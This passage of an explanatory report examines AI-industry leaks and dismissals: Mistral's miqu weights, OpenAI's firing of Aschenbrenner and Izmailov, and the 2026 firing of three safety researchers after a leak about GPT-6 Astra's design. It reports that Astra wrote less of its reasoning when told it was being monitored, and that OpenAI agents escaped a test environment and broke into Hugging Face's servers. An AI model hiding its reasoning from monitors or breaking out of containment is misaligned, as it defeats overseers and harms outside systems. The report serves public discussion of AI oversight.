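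### The "miqu" leak at Mistral

A second leak of weights, in January 2024, has a clearer explanation. On or about 28 January, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unfamiliar model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that in most early user tests, miqu-1-70b equalled or beat the best model openly released by the French company Mistral. Some people guessed that Mistral had leaked it for publicity.

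Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave a different account in a post on X quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. He wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked the model. He described it as an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 for a few selected customers and distributed "quite openly". The leaked copy was watermarked and quantised, meaning that Mistral had stored its weights less precisely to save memory.

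That statement makes Mistral's claim clear and is much more than Meta ever offered, but it is still one party's account. Mensch named neither the customer nor the employee, and he did not explain how he knew, though he may have learned this from the watermark. His account also places the fault outside Mistral. But it was unflattering to admit that an early customer had let a model out, and nobody has offered evidence against his account.

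Mistral had shared its model with far fewer organisations than Meta had invited to apply, but the model still leaked. One possible reason is that many people at each customer may have been able to copy the files, and a developer that vets its customers seldom gets to choose their staff. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a company has five customers and each recipient has a one in a thousand chance of leaking. If each customer counts as one recipient, the risk of a leak is 0.5%. If 50 people at each customer can copy the files, there are 250 recipients and the risk is about 22%.

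Mensch did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files. According to VentureBeat, he commented *Might consider attribution* on the model's page, and users replied with jokes, thanks and requests for a more precise copy. One commenter objected that the model was stolen and that people were now demanding even more. Mistral had less reason to worry than Meta, because it had already replaced the leaked model with better ones, while LLaMA was a week old when it leaked.

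## Why did OpenAI dismiss two researchers in April 2024?

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking, according to a source who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. OpenAI has not said publicly what either man allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner says that his supposed leak was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He also says that OpenAI would have warned him rather than fired him if he hadn't already complained to its board about poor security. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his departure. Almost nothing about Izmailov's side is public.

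### The first reports

OpenAI reportedly dismissed the two researchers for leaking information. The Information relied on one person with knowledge of the situation and wrote that it wasn't clear what the two men had leaked. *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks* (Hemmadi, 2024) summarised the story for a Canadian news site on 12 April 2024. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK's summary of the same story. The Information described Aschenbrenner as an ally of OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had joined the failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. The dismissals were among the first known staffing changes since Altman had returned to the board in March.

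The Decoder speculated in *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* that the leak might have involved Q*, an OpenAI reasoning project, because it was the only recent major leak the site knew of and the two men's work seemed to fit. Nobody has produced evidence for this. Gizmodo wrote that both men had leaked to journalists, but Aschenbrenner said the recipients were researchers.

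Izmailov has no published account to compare with OpenAI's or Aschenbrenner's. The Information reported that he worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team, and that is nearly everything on record about his part in the affair. One story named both men, but that doesn't show that they shared the same material or acted together. Neither Aschenbrenner's explanation of his own dismissal nor OpenAI's case against him establishes whether Izmailov leaked anything.

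### Aschenbrenner's account

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and he lost his job at a foundation it funded. He worked on the superalignment team, which OpenAI set up that July to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. In June 2024 he gave his side in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview of more than four hours with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

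He said he had written an internal memo in 2023 calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, most of whom told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, after what he called a major security incident at OpenAI, he also sent it to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the leadership was very unhappy, apparently because the board had pressed them about security. Human resources gave him a formal warning, and he said the person handling it told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

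OpenAI fired him months later. First, a lawyer took him aside for a chat that, he said, quickly turned adversarial. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress and on how well a company should protect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything the human brain can do. The lawyer also asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company and what he had been doing while the board was trying to remove Altman. OpenAI then talked to a couple of his colleagues and went through the files and messages from his time there.

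The search turned up the document. Aschenbrenner had spent a day in 2023 writing down ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI, and had shared them with three outside researchers. He says he first checked the text for anything sensitive. He removed a mention of a future computing cluster from the outside copy. The document also linked to internal slides, which the recipients couldn't open. When he pressed OpenAI to name the confidential part, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness.

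By his account, OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming because he hadn't at first remembered who had received the document. He replied that he had shared it from his work account more than six months earlier and hadn't tried to hide it. He said the company also objected to his discussions of policy with outsiders, including someone at a think tank, in which he predicted that AGI would become a government project.

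He said OpenAI told him it was firing him, instead of giving him a warning, because he had already received one over the memo.

### OpenAI's replies

For its article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, Transformer asked OpenAI to comment on the interview, but the company did not respond. More than a week later, the blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI #8* that the company was still silent and cautioned readers that they had heard only one side.

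In July the spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times that OpenAI appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but that this "did not lead to his separation". She added that the company disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work. According to Goldman (2025), OpenAI also disputed his account of how he left. Bourgeois did not list the disputed claims, so it's unclear whether OpenAI denies the formal warning, the questions about loyalty or the line it supposedly called confidential.

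The two versions may be closer than they sound. If the document alone would have earned Aschenbrenner a warning, and the earlier warning turned that into a dismissal, he could truthfully say that he would have kept his job had he never sent the memo, while OpenAI could say that it fired him for a leak. OpenAI might also distinguish between his concerns, which it says it appreciated, and the way he pressed them. That would be a weak defence if it objected to his taking them to the board.

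OpenAI broadened its denial in October 2026, when it dismissed three more safety researchers (discussed below). It said that it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns and never has, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

### Could the memo or the document justify dismissal?

Sending the memo to the board was not a leak, because the board oversees OpenAI and its members were entitled to read about the company's security. Patel called it odd to treat the board as an external actor, and Aschenbrenner confirmed that the leak allegation concerned only the planning document.

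A company can still object to how an employee behaves. Aschenbrenner concedes that he probably wasn't at his most diplomatic, and a current OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Aschenbrenner's willingness to annoy senior people had been alarming. If someone did complain about racism, the complaint may have had a legal basis. Federal and California law prevent OpenAI from barring people because of their nationality, so a memo that proposed screening staff by country would have given human resources a real problem, while one about access controls would not. Outsiders can't tell which kind it was without the text. Either way, it is hard to see how warning directors about a security weakness would justify dismissal by itself, since they can't oversee a risk they don't know about.

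The document is a better candidate for an unauthorized disclosure because it did leave the company. If it contained confidential material and Aschenbrenner had no permission to share it, the disclosure was unauthorized, however friendly the readers were. His defence is that staff shared safety ideas with outside researchers all the time, which is plausible given the fairly open research culture that Reuters described. He shared the file openly, which suggests that he thought he was allowed to but doesn't show that he was.

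The line about 2027–2028 looks weak as a secret. OpenAI had announced in July 2023 that it aimed to achieve superalignment within four years (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*), which points to mid-2027, and Aschenbrenner says he wrote the document a couple of months after the announcement. But hoping to solve a safety problem by 2027 is a little different from planning for AGI by 2027–2028, and the public goal doesn't cover the part about preparedness timelines. An outsider might have learned from that part that OpenAI was avoiding deadlines for its safety preparations, which would have been of little use to a rival but could have embarrassed the company. A non-disclosure agreement might well cover it even though a trade secret claim would probably fail.

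The deleted reference to the cluster matters more, because a rival who knew the size or date of OpenAI's next cluster could estimate how large a model OpenAI was about to train. If the copy sent to the three researchers still included that detail, Aschenbrenner's case is much weaker than he made it sound. OpenAI presumably still has the file and could check whether it did.

Several other records would help to decide between the two explanations:

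- The written warning, and anything OpenAI wrote down about its reasons for the dismissal, would show whether the company itself connected the memo with the penalty.
- OpenAI's rules on outside feedback in 2023 would show whether he needed permission. Its treatment of other staff who shared similar documents matters even more. If it let them off, the leak begins to look like a pretext.
- The reason for the investigation is also missing. Aschenbrenner says that the lawyer questioned him before the search that found the document, so that document can't have prompted the inquiry. But OpenAI may have been looking for a different leak and come across this one.

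Aschenbrenner has also argued that the dismissal was politically motivated. He was an ally of Sutskever and had refused to sign the staff letter calling for Altman's return during the November crisis. The question about loyalty, if the lawyer asked it, fits this theory. But Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Sutskever, did not sign the letter either, and he stayed at OpenAI until he resigned in May 2024. Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI promoted him only a few months before it fired him. That was probably after the warning over the memo, so the leadership's anger had not immediately blocked his advancement. But Sutskever was the one who had praised him for the promotion, and Sutskever was barely visible in public after November.

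Aschenbrenner has a stake in how his account is received. He gave it to a friend on the day he released a series of essays, while he was starting an investment firm. He said dozens of former colleagues found the dismissal "insane", but we have only his word for that. He also volunteered facts that don't flatter him, such as the warning and the recipients he forgot, and he turned down equity worth close to a million dollars because he didn't want to sign OpenAI's exit agreement (the later section on the law discusses such contracts). This makes it more likely that he believes his account, though he could still be wrong about OpenAI's reasons.

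Some former colleagues remember Aschenbrenner as careless with secrets. Several researchers told Goldman that he had told Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, how many GPUs (the chips used to train AI) OpenAI had during a conversation at a holiday party. Two people said they had overheard the remark. Aschenbrenner and Wang denied through spokespeople that the exchange took place, and Goldman reports that the alleged exchange had nothing to do with the dismissal.

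Aschenbrenner admits sharing the document. If he has described it accurately, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI found a small breach and punished it severely because its leaders were already tired of him. The earlier warning would explain that severity. But the public hasn't seen the document, and if it contained more than he says, the leak alone might have been enough reason to fire him.

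### The 2023 intrusion

Aschenbrenner could have been right about OpenAI's security and still have broken its rules. The best early evidence on security came from a July 2024 New York Times story, which The Star also published as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Two people familiar with the incident told the Times that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems where the company houses and builds its AI.

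Executives told the staff about the theft at a meeting in April 2023. They did not announce it publicly, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they didn't regard the theft as a threat to national security. They did not inform the FBI or other law enforcement.

A hacker from outside the company obtained technical secrets, which supports the memo's warning about their theft. If a lone individual could do that, a state intelligence service probably could too. The hacker never reached the systems that held model weights, so the intrusion doesn't support the memo's fear about those. It also doesn't show that China or any other government had stolen anything. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was working alone, but they had not asked the police to check.

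It is uncertain whether this was the incident that made Aschenbrenner go to the board. The Star's text presents it that way and says he alluded to the breach on the podcast. But he told Patel that the incident happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo, and the superalignment team did not exist until July 2023, three months after OpenAI told its staff about the hacker. The dates would fit if he was at the company by the spring, before the team formed. Patel's transcript does not resolve the question, since a footnote says only that an item previously linked there was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant.

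Other staff shared Aschenbrenner's worry. People familiar with the matter later told Reuters that some employees had raised concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, arguing that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information with relative ease. Some of those employees also took their concerns to the board. If OpenAI gave none of them a formal warning, something about Aschenbrenner or his memo must have been different.

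OpenAI responded in 2024 through its head of security, Matt Knight, who told the Times that the company had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT. Asked about the later accounts, OpenAI told Reuters that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection. People also disagreed about how much a theft would have mattered at the time. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the Times that it probably wouldn't be hugely harmful to society if someone else got hold of her company's latest technology. Aschenbrenner was more concerned about future systems, which would build on today's training methods.

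### Aschenbrenner after OpenAI

The superalignment team dissolved within weeks of the dismissals, after Sutskever and Leike left. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner published his essays as the 165-page *Situational Awareness*, which argued that AGI was close and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He also started a hedge fund of the same name. Some former colleagues suspected that he had been preparing all this while still at OpenAI, but Goldman reports this only as speculation.

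The fund began with about $225 million, according to Protos' *Leopold Aschenbrenner is back to losing money in AI stocks* (2026), and its backers included Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe. It grew, partly on borrowed money, to more than $45 billion by the start of July 2026. AI shares then fell sharply, and the fund had to sell its publicly traded holdings to the investment firm Citadel, which left it with about $10 billion. By September it was buying again. In November, NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) reported that all the holdings in the fund's latest filing had lost value since the end of September, though the filing doesn't show whether the fund still owned them.

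A letter from Aschenbrenner to his investors leaked in late November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Изтекло писмо за ИИ* (Vesti.bg, 2026). In it he predicted that AGI would arrive between mid-2027 and the end of 2028, close to the dates in the line he says OpenAI had called confidential.

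## Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers in 2026?

OpenAI dismissed the AI safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the end of September 2026, saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and that OpenAI was punishing them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this. The dismissals grew out of an inquiry into a leak to the press, and nobody has publicly identified the leaker.

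The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. Most of what outsiders know about the inquiry comes from a longer account the newspaper published later that month, which Hindustan Times also ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The Journal's reporters spoke to OpenAI and to the three former employees, and many of the details come from only one side.

### The report on Astra's design

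On 1 September, two days before OpenAI began to release its GPT-6 Astra model, The Information reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance and would also make it reveal less of its "thinking" (*OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*).

Astra is a reasoning model, so it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and reading it to catch misbehaviour is called chain-of-thought monitoring. The text is an imperfect record because every model also does some of its work without writing it down. The reported technique, called "recurrent depth" or "opaque recurrence", lets a model do more of this unwritten work. Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026) reports that the model processes the same query several times in a loop before moving on.

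As a simplified, made-up example, suppose a model has 100 layers of computation and passes its input through them once for each word it writes. Reasoning that needs more than 100 successive steps then has to go through the written text, where a person can read it. If the model instead loops through the same layers four times, it can take 400 steps between one word and the next, so the more loops a developer adds, the less the model needs to write.

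This makes the design commercially valuable. Mint's opinion column *Caution* explained that models could be more powerful and cheaper to run if they spelled out less of their reasoning. A rival that knew how OpenAI had made the technique work could apply it to its own models with less trial and error. But competitors may already have had the general idea and lacked only the details, since two days after the Astra report, The Information ran a newsletter headed *New Reasoning Strategies Sweep Through OpenAI, Other Developers*.

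The same design worries safety researchers. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning to work out what had happened. Ryan Greenblatt, who led the analysis, wrote that it would have been much harder without these transcripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026). Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but he feared that OpenAI could now increase the looping until monitoring stopped working.

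Within days, OpenAI confirmed part of the safety problem in the system card, the safety document it published with the model. The company reported that Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. It also reported that in one evaluation, telling the model that someone was monitoring its reasoning led it to write less. How the design worked stayed secret, but that matters more to a competitor than to most members of the public. It is impossible to tell whether OpenAI would have been as frank without The Information's story.

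Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the story "confused" but offered no correction, and Infobae noted that he did not deny OpenAI had used the technique. He said that preserving chain-of-thought monitoring was a central goal of OpenAI's research, and he worried publicly about a race towards models that nobody could monitor. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. OpenAI then opened a leak inquiry, which suggests that at least some of the story was accurate.

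### Three employees and an outside critic

The three had started that 2025 paper before they joined OpenAI, and Korbak and Balesni were its lead authors. Their co-authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. After the dismissals, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, in which they described what each had done at the company.

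Korbak, who had previously worked at Anthropic, joined OpenAI to work on chain-of-thought monitoring and helped find out why it had become less effective in models like Astra. OpenAI had allowed METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the company's technical point of contact for METR. He must therefore have known a good deal about a secret OpenAI wanted to protect, and his job required him to talk to outsiders about a related subject.

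Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models. At OpenAI he worked on detecting misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. He was also trying to get rival companies to agree on limits for models whose reasoning people could not read.

Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and then helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research could keep up. According to the three researchers, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition calling for pacing. No public evidence shows that she worked on the Astra design or took part in the discussions with METR, so it's less clear how she became part of a leak inquiry about them.

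Greenblatt, the outsider at the centre of the inquiry, was then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Over the summer he had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written their own version, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Balesni told the Journal that he then shared it with Greenblatt, after removing company secrets and getting OpenAI's authorisation to discuss it with him.

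METR also hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the logs from the Hugging Face attack. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was both an approved investigator of one incident and a public campaigner on the design of AI models. He might have been entitled to see an agent's logs as an investigator but not to hear about Astra's architecture as a campaigner, and a conversation could easily move from one subject to the other.

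OpenAI's leaders had already worried about how much outsiders should be allowed to see. Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, wanted to make sure that third parties could not view the company's intellectual property. Korbak raised concerns internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and named Korbak to the team working with METR.

### The phones and the dismissals

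Within weeks of the Astra report, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. In September its security team called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators said they suspected Greenblatt and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages with him.

The security officers found that some of the three had set messages in those chats to delete automatically after a chosen time, so the officers could not read any that had already been deleted. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. According to The Indian Express (2026), Korbak wrote that the company's head of safety told him they no longer trusted him, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out.

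According to the former employees, OpenAI gave different reasons for the dismissals in different settings. The table lists those reasons, the replies, and the records that would help to check them.

| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, by the employee's account | The employee's reply | Records that would help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | He had dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job | OpenAI's instructions to him on contact with METR, and his Slack messages with Greenblatt |
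| Balesni | He had spoken too much to third-party safety organisations | He had permission, and he removed secrets before sharing anything | The authorisation, and the copy of the proposal that Greenblatt received |
| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked | Her requests to the IT department, and the mail server's logs |

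OpenAI has not published its own account of those meetings. Its first statement, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, referred to policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". "Accessing" could cover both what Wang described and the contacts with outsiders.

### The letter and OpenAI's answer

The three sent a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and posted it on X on 8 October. They wrote that OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside auditors and should avoid making its models any harder to monitor. They also asked the company to protect open discussion between its safety researchers and outside experts, and to explain how staff could work with such experts "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

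An OpenAI research leader had written to staff the day before that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report. OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October, saying that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied that the dismissals were about raising safety concerns and said it would remain extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

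The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was unimpressed by OpenAI's agreement with the letter, writing that the company would have expressed strong support for the recommendations whether or not it meant it. He thought OpenAI would have to convince its staff that safety advocacy had played no part in the dismissals.

### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI had good grounds for an inquiry, because details of an unreleased model's design had apparently reached a reporter. Asking about Greenblatt was understandable, because he had campaigned on this kind of design and was in contact with OpenAI staff who knew about it.

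Korbak had approval to contact Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack, but he also used Signal. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had not approved Signal, though its use wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. When messages about sensitive work disappear, an employer can't check whether the conversation stayed within the rules. A company might reasonably stop trusting someone with its most secret designs for that reason alone, even if it can't prove a leak.

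OpenAI's earlier treatment of the three also counts in its favour. Korbak had written publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and was glad that he could say so. Balesni had posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. OpenAI tolerated both statements and chose Korbak to work with METR, which makes it less likely that the dismissals were meant to silence safety advocates. Hundreds of other employees also signed the petition on pacing, and no mass dismissals were reported.

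OpenAI may have stopped tolerating the three researchers after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack at the end of August, because the report alarmed the public much more than the company's critics had before. That would explain why OpenAI dismissed them in the autumn and not in the summer. But the Astra leak came only days after the report and explains the timing equally well.

OpenAI's silence about the details isn't evidence of bad faith either. The company said it generally keeps employment matters private, and it may have learned to say less from its experience with Leopold Aschenbrenner. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner explicitly what he had done wrong, and that the explanation made the company look worse.

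### The case for the researchers

The three deny being The Information's source and say they had no reason to be, because the story undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits to designs that hide a model's reasoning. This is plausible, because such talks depend on companies trusting one another's staff with sensitive subjects. But someone worried about the technique might also have hoped that publicity would put pressure on OpenAI. Still, a board member and a senior executive were already listening to Balesni, so he had less reason to go to the press than an employee whom nobody listened to.

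Their work also required them to talk to outsiders. METR could hardly investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents without asking OpenAI's staff questions, and Balesni could not negotiate an agreement between companies without talking to the other companies. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. If so, an employee could have acted reasonably in August and found in September that the company took a stricter view. They also wrote that Balesni checked with his managers throughout.

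Disappearing messages also have an innocent use, since deleting old messages limits what a thief can learn from a stolen phone. Korbak called them a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley, and someone discussing an unresolved security incident would have good reason to use them. Their use is therefore weak evidence that anyone meant to hide a leak, even if it broke a rule on approved apps.

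OpenAI's promise to forgive good-faith mistakes makes Wang's case particularly hard to understand. By her account, she told the IT department nearly a year earlier that she no longer needed access to the executive's inbox, but nobody removed it. Her phone's mail app combined the executive's mail with hers. In September she accidentally opened a sensitive message, told the executive within minutes and asked again for the access to end. She said she did not share the contents. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

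OpenAI did not give the researchers written reasons for firing them. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns and predicted that it would not, "because our firing was pretextual". He also wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to Associated Press (2026). Korbak believed that OpenAI had dismissed him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

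### Gaps on both sides

OpenAI has never publicly said that any of the three leaked the Astra design to The Information. That accusation would need evidence that one of them told Greenblatt something confidential and that Greenblatt passed it to a reporter. Greenblatt told the Journal that he took confidentiality very seriously and never shared such information with reporters.

His denial doesn't settle whether an employee told him about Astra's design without permission, which would have been an unauthorized disclosure even if he never repeated it. If he was the reporter's source, he might have learned about the design from somebody else, since people at several AI companies were discussing such models that summer. The Information's source might also have had nothing to do with any of them. OpenAI could then have found the Signal chats while looking for somebody else, much as Aschenbrenner's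 planning document came to light in a search that the document could not have prompted.

The three researchers' accounts also have gaps. Korbak wrote on 8 October that OpenAI had given him "no details on what I said or did or when". About two weeks later, he told the Journal that OpenAI had complained of unsanctioned channels, and he and Balesni said that its leaders had cited their disappearing messages. These statements are compatible if OpenAI named Signal but never identified a particular message. But the October letter does not mention Signal, so its readers would not have known that the app was part of the dispute. The use of Signal may be part of what OpenAI meant by a breach "beyond" the letter.

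The researchers also have not explained why they used Signal for work they could have discussed on OpenAI's Slack. The reason might simply be habit or convenience. But the loss of the messages hurts the researchers as much as OpenAI, because they can no longer use them to support their account. Greenblatt might have kept some record of the conversations, though a setting that deletes messages normally deletes them from both phones.

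Wang's case depends on the difference between "repeatedly accessing" an inbox and opening one message by mistake. Both descriptions could be honest, because an app that fetches mail from two accounts may connect to the server many times a day even if its owner never looks at the second account. The server's logs might show whether that happened or whether someone opened a series of the executive's messages.

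The three also wrote that people at OpenAI were circulating allegations about the sharing of a "board-level memo". They said the company had never raised these allegations with them, and they believed the allegations rested on a mistaken assumption. Neither side has said what the memo was. If OpenAI suspects one of them of sharing it, the investigators should say so in their report and show whether OpenAI asked that person about it before the dismissal. If it did not ask, that would be a serious weakness in an investigation that the company called thorough.

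The most useful record would explain how OpenAI chose the penalty. The inquiry also questioned other employees, and if some of them had used Signal with outside researchers and kept their jobs, the three dismissed researchers' claim of a pretext would look much stronger. OpenAI's account would be easier to believe if it had dismissed everyone who used Signal this way, or if the three had ignored an earlier warning.

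On the public evidence, OpenAI probably found that Korbak and Balesni had used an unapproved channel with someone it suspected of leaking, but there is no public evidence that they told him a secret. Their use of the channel could still explain a loss of trust without any plot against safety advocates, especially in a company that had just lost control of a valuable design. It doesn't explain why a warning wouldn't have been enough for Korbak and Balesni, or why OpenAI dismissed Wang, which it has explained even less.

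### Questions from Congress

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals and called the three "apparent whistleblowers". *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep a pause on the company's most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

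To answer the question about what the three researchers had shared, OpenAI would have to either name some information or admit that its case rested on the channel they had used. The lawmakers' description of the three as whistleblowers is open to dispute. The three deny disclosing anything confidential, and most of their known warnings went to colleagues, managers and a board member. Those warnings count as whistleblowing in the broad sense described in the first section, but they were not leaks.

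In the letter, the lawmakers also wrote, citing the New York Times, that two OpenAI employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Casar had asked OpenAI about its security failures in August, and the company's answer of 31 August did not mention those warnings. He had already judged that answer and one from Anthropic inadequate in his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

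The lawmakers asked OpenAI to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. A letter from individual members of Congress doesn't compel a company to respond, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

None of the three appears to have sued OpenAI, so no court has had a reason to examine their dismissals. California sued the company on 16 November over the security of its models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). That case might bring out documents about what employees told their managers before the Hugging Face attack, but it doesn't obviously require the records of the September inquiry. The later section on the law discusses whether any of the three's disclosures were legally protected.

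### What staff may tell outside evaluators

Companies have since written down more of the rules that the three said were missing. Anthropic was first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

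Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks, except about certain categories of information, including model architectures, which it said had a high risk of leaking. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, but the company can remove customer data, legally privileged material and some architecture details. METR can say that Anthropic removed something and whether it thinks the removal was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic had set up three levels of access, with METR alone at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish.

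A rule like this would have given Korbak and Balesni a clearer line, because employees who know that architecture is off limits don't have to guess how much of it they may tell an outside investigator. The rule also creates a problem for safety, because the Astra dispute was about an architecture that made a model harder to monitor. METR's team could still test whether an Anthropic model's written reasoning revealed its misbehaviour, and they might notice if the reasoning became less revealing. But they would find it much harder to learn from staff that a new design was the cause, or that the company planned to push the design further.

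METR's first report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), showed how much the exceptions could cover. It examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR published a table describing the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see roughly what is missing but have to take METR's word for what it means.

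About a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell well short of Altman's 12 September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. For example, the evaluators have no access to OpenAI's Slack, and the company limits whom they can talk to.

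The scope is also narrow. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at a task. METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment and wanted to examine internal incidents like the Hugging Face attack. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but may not publish results about models that the company uses only internally.

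Apollo's terms deal most directly with what employees say. Its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

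The attestation rule is sensible in that an employee may be wrong, and a casual remark is poor evidence for a published finding. But it also gives OpenAI some control over warnings that only staff could supply. Suppose a researcher tells Apollo that the company ignored a failed safety test, and the test records are outside Apollo's agreed access. If OpenAI refused to confirm the statement, Apollo could report the refusal but not what the researcher had said.

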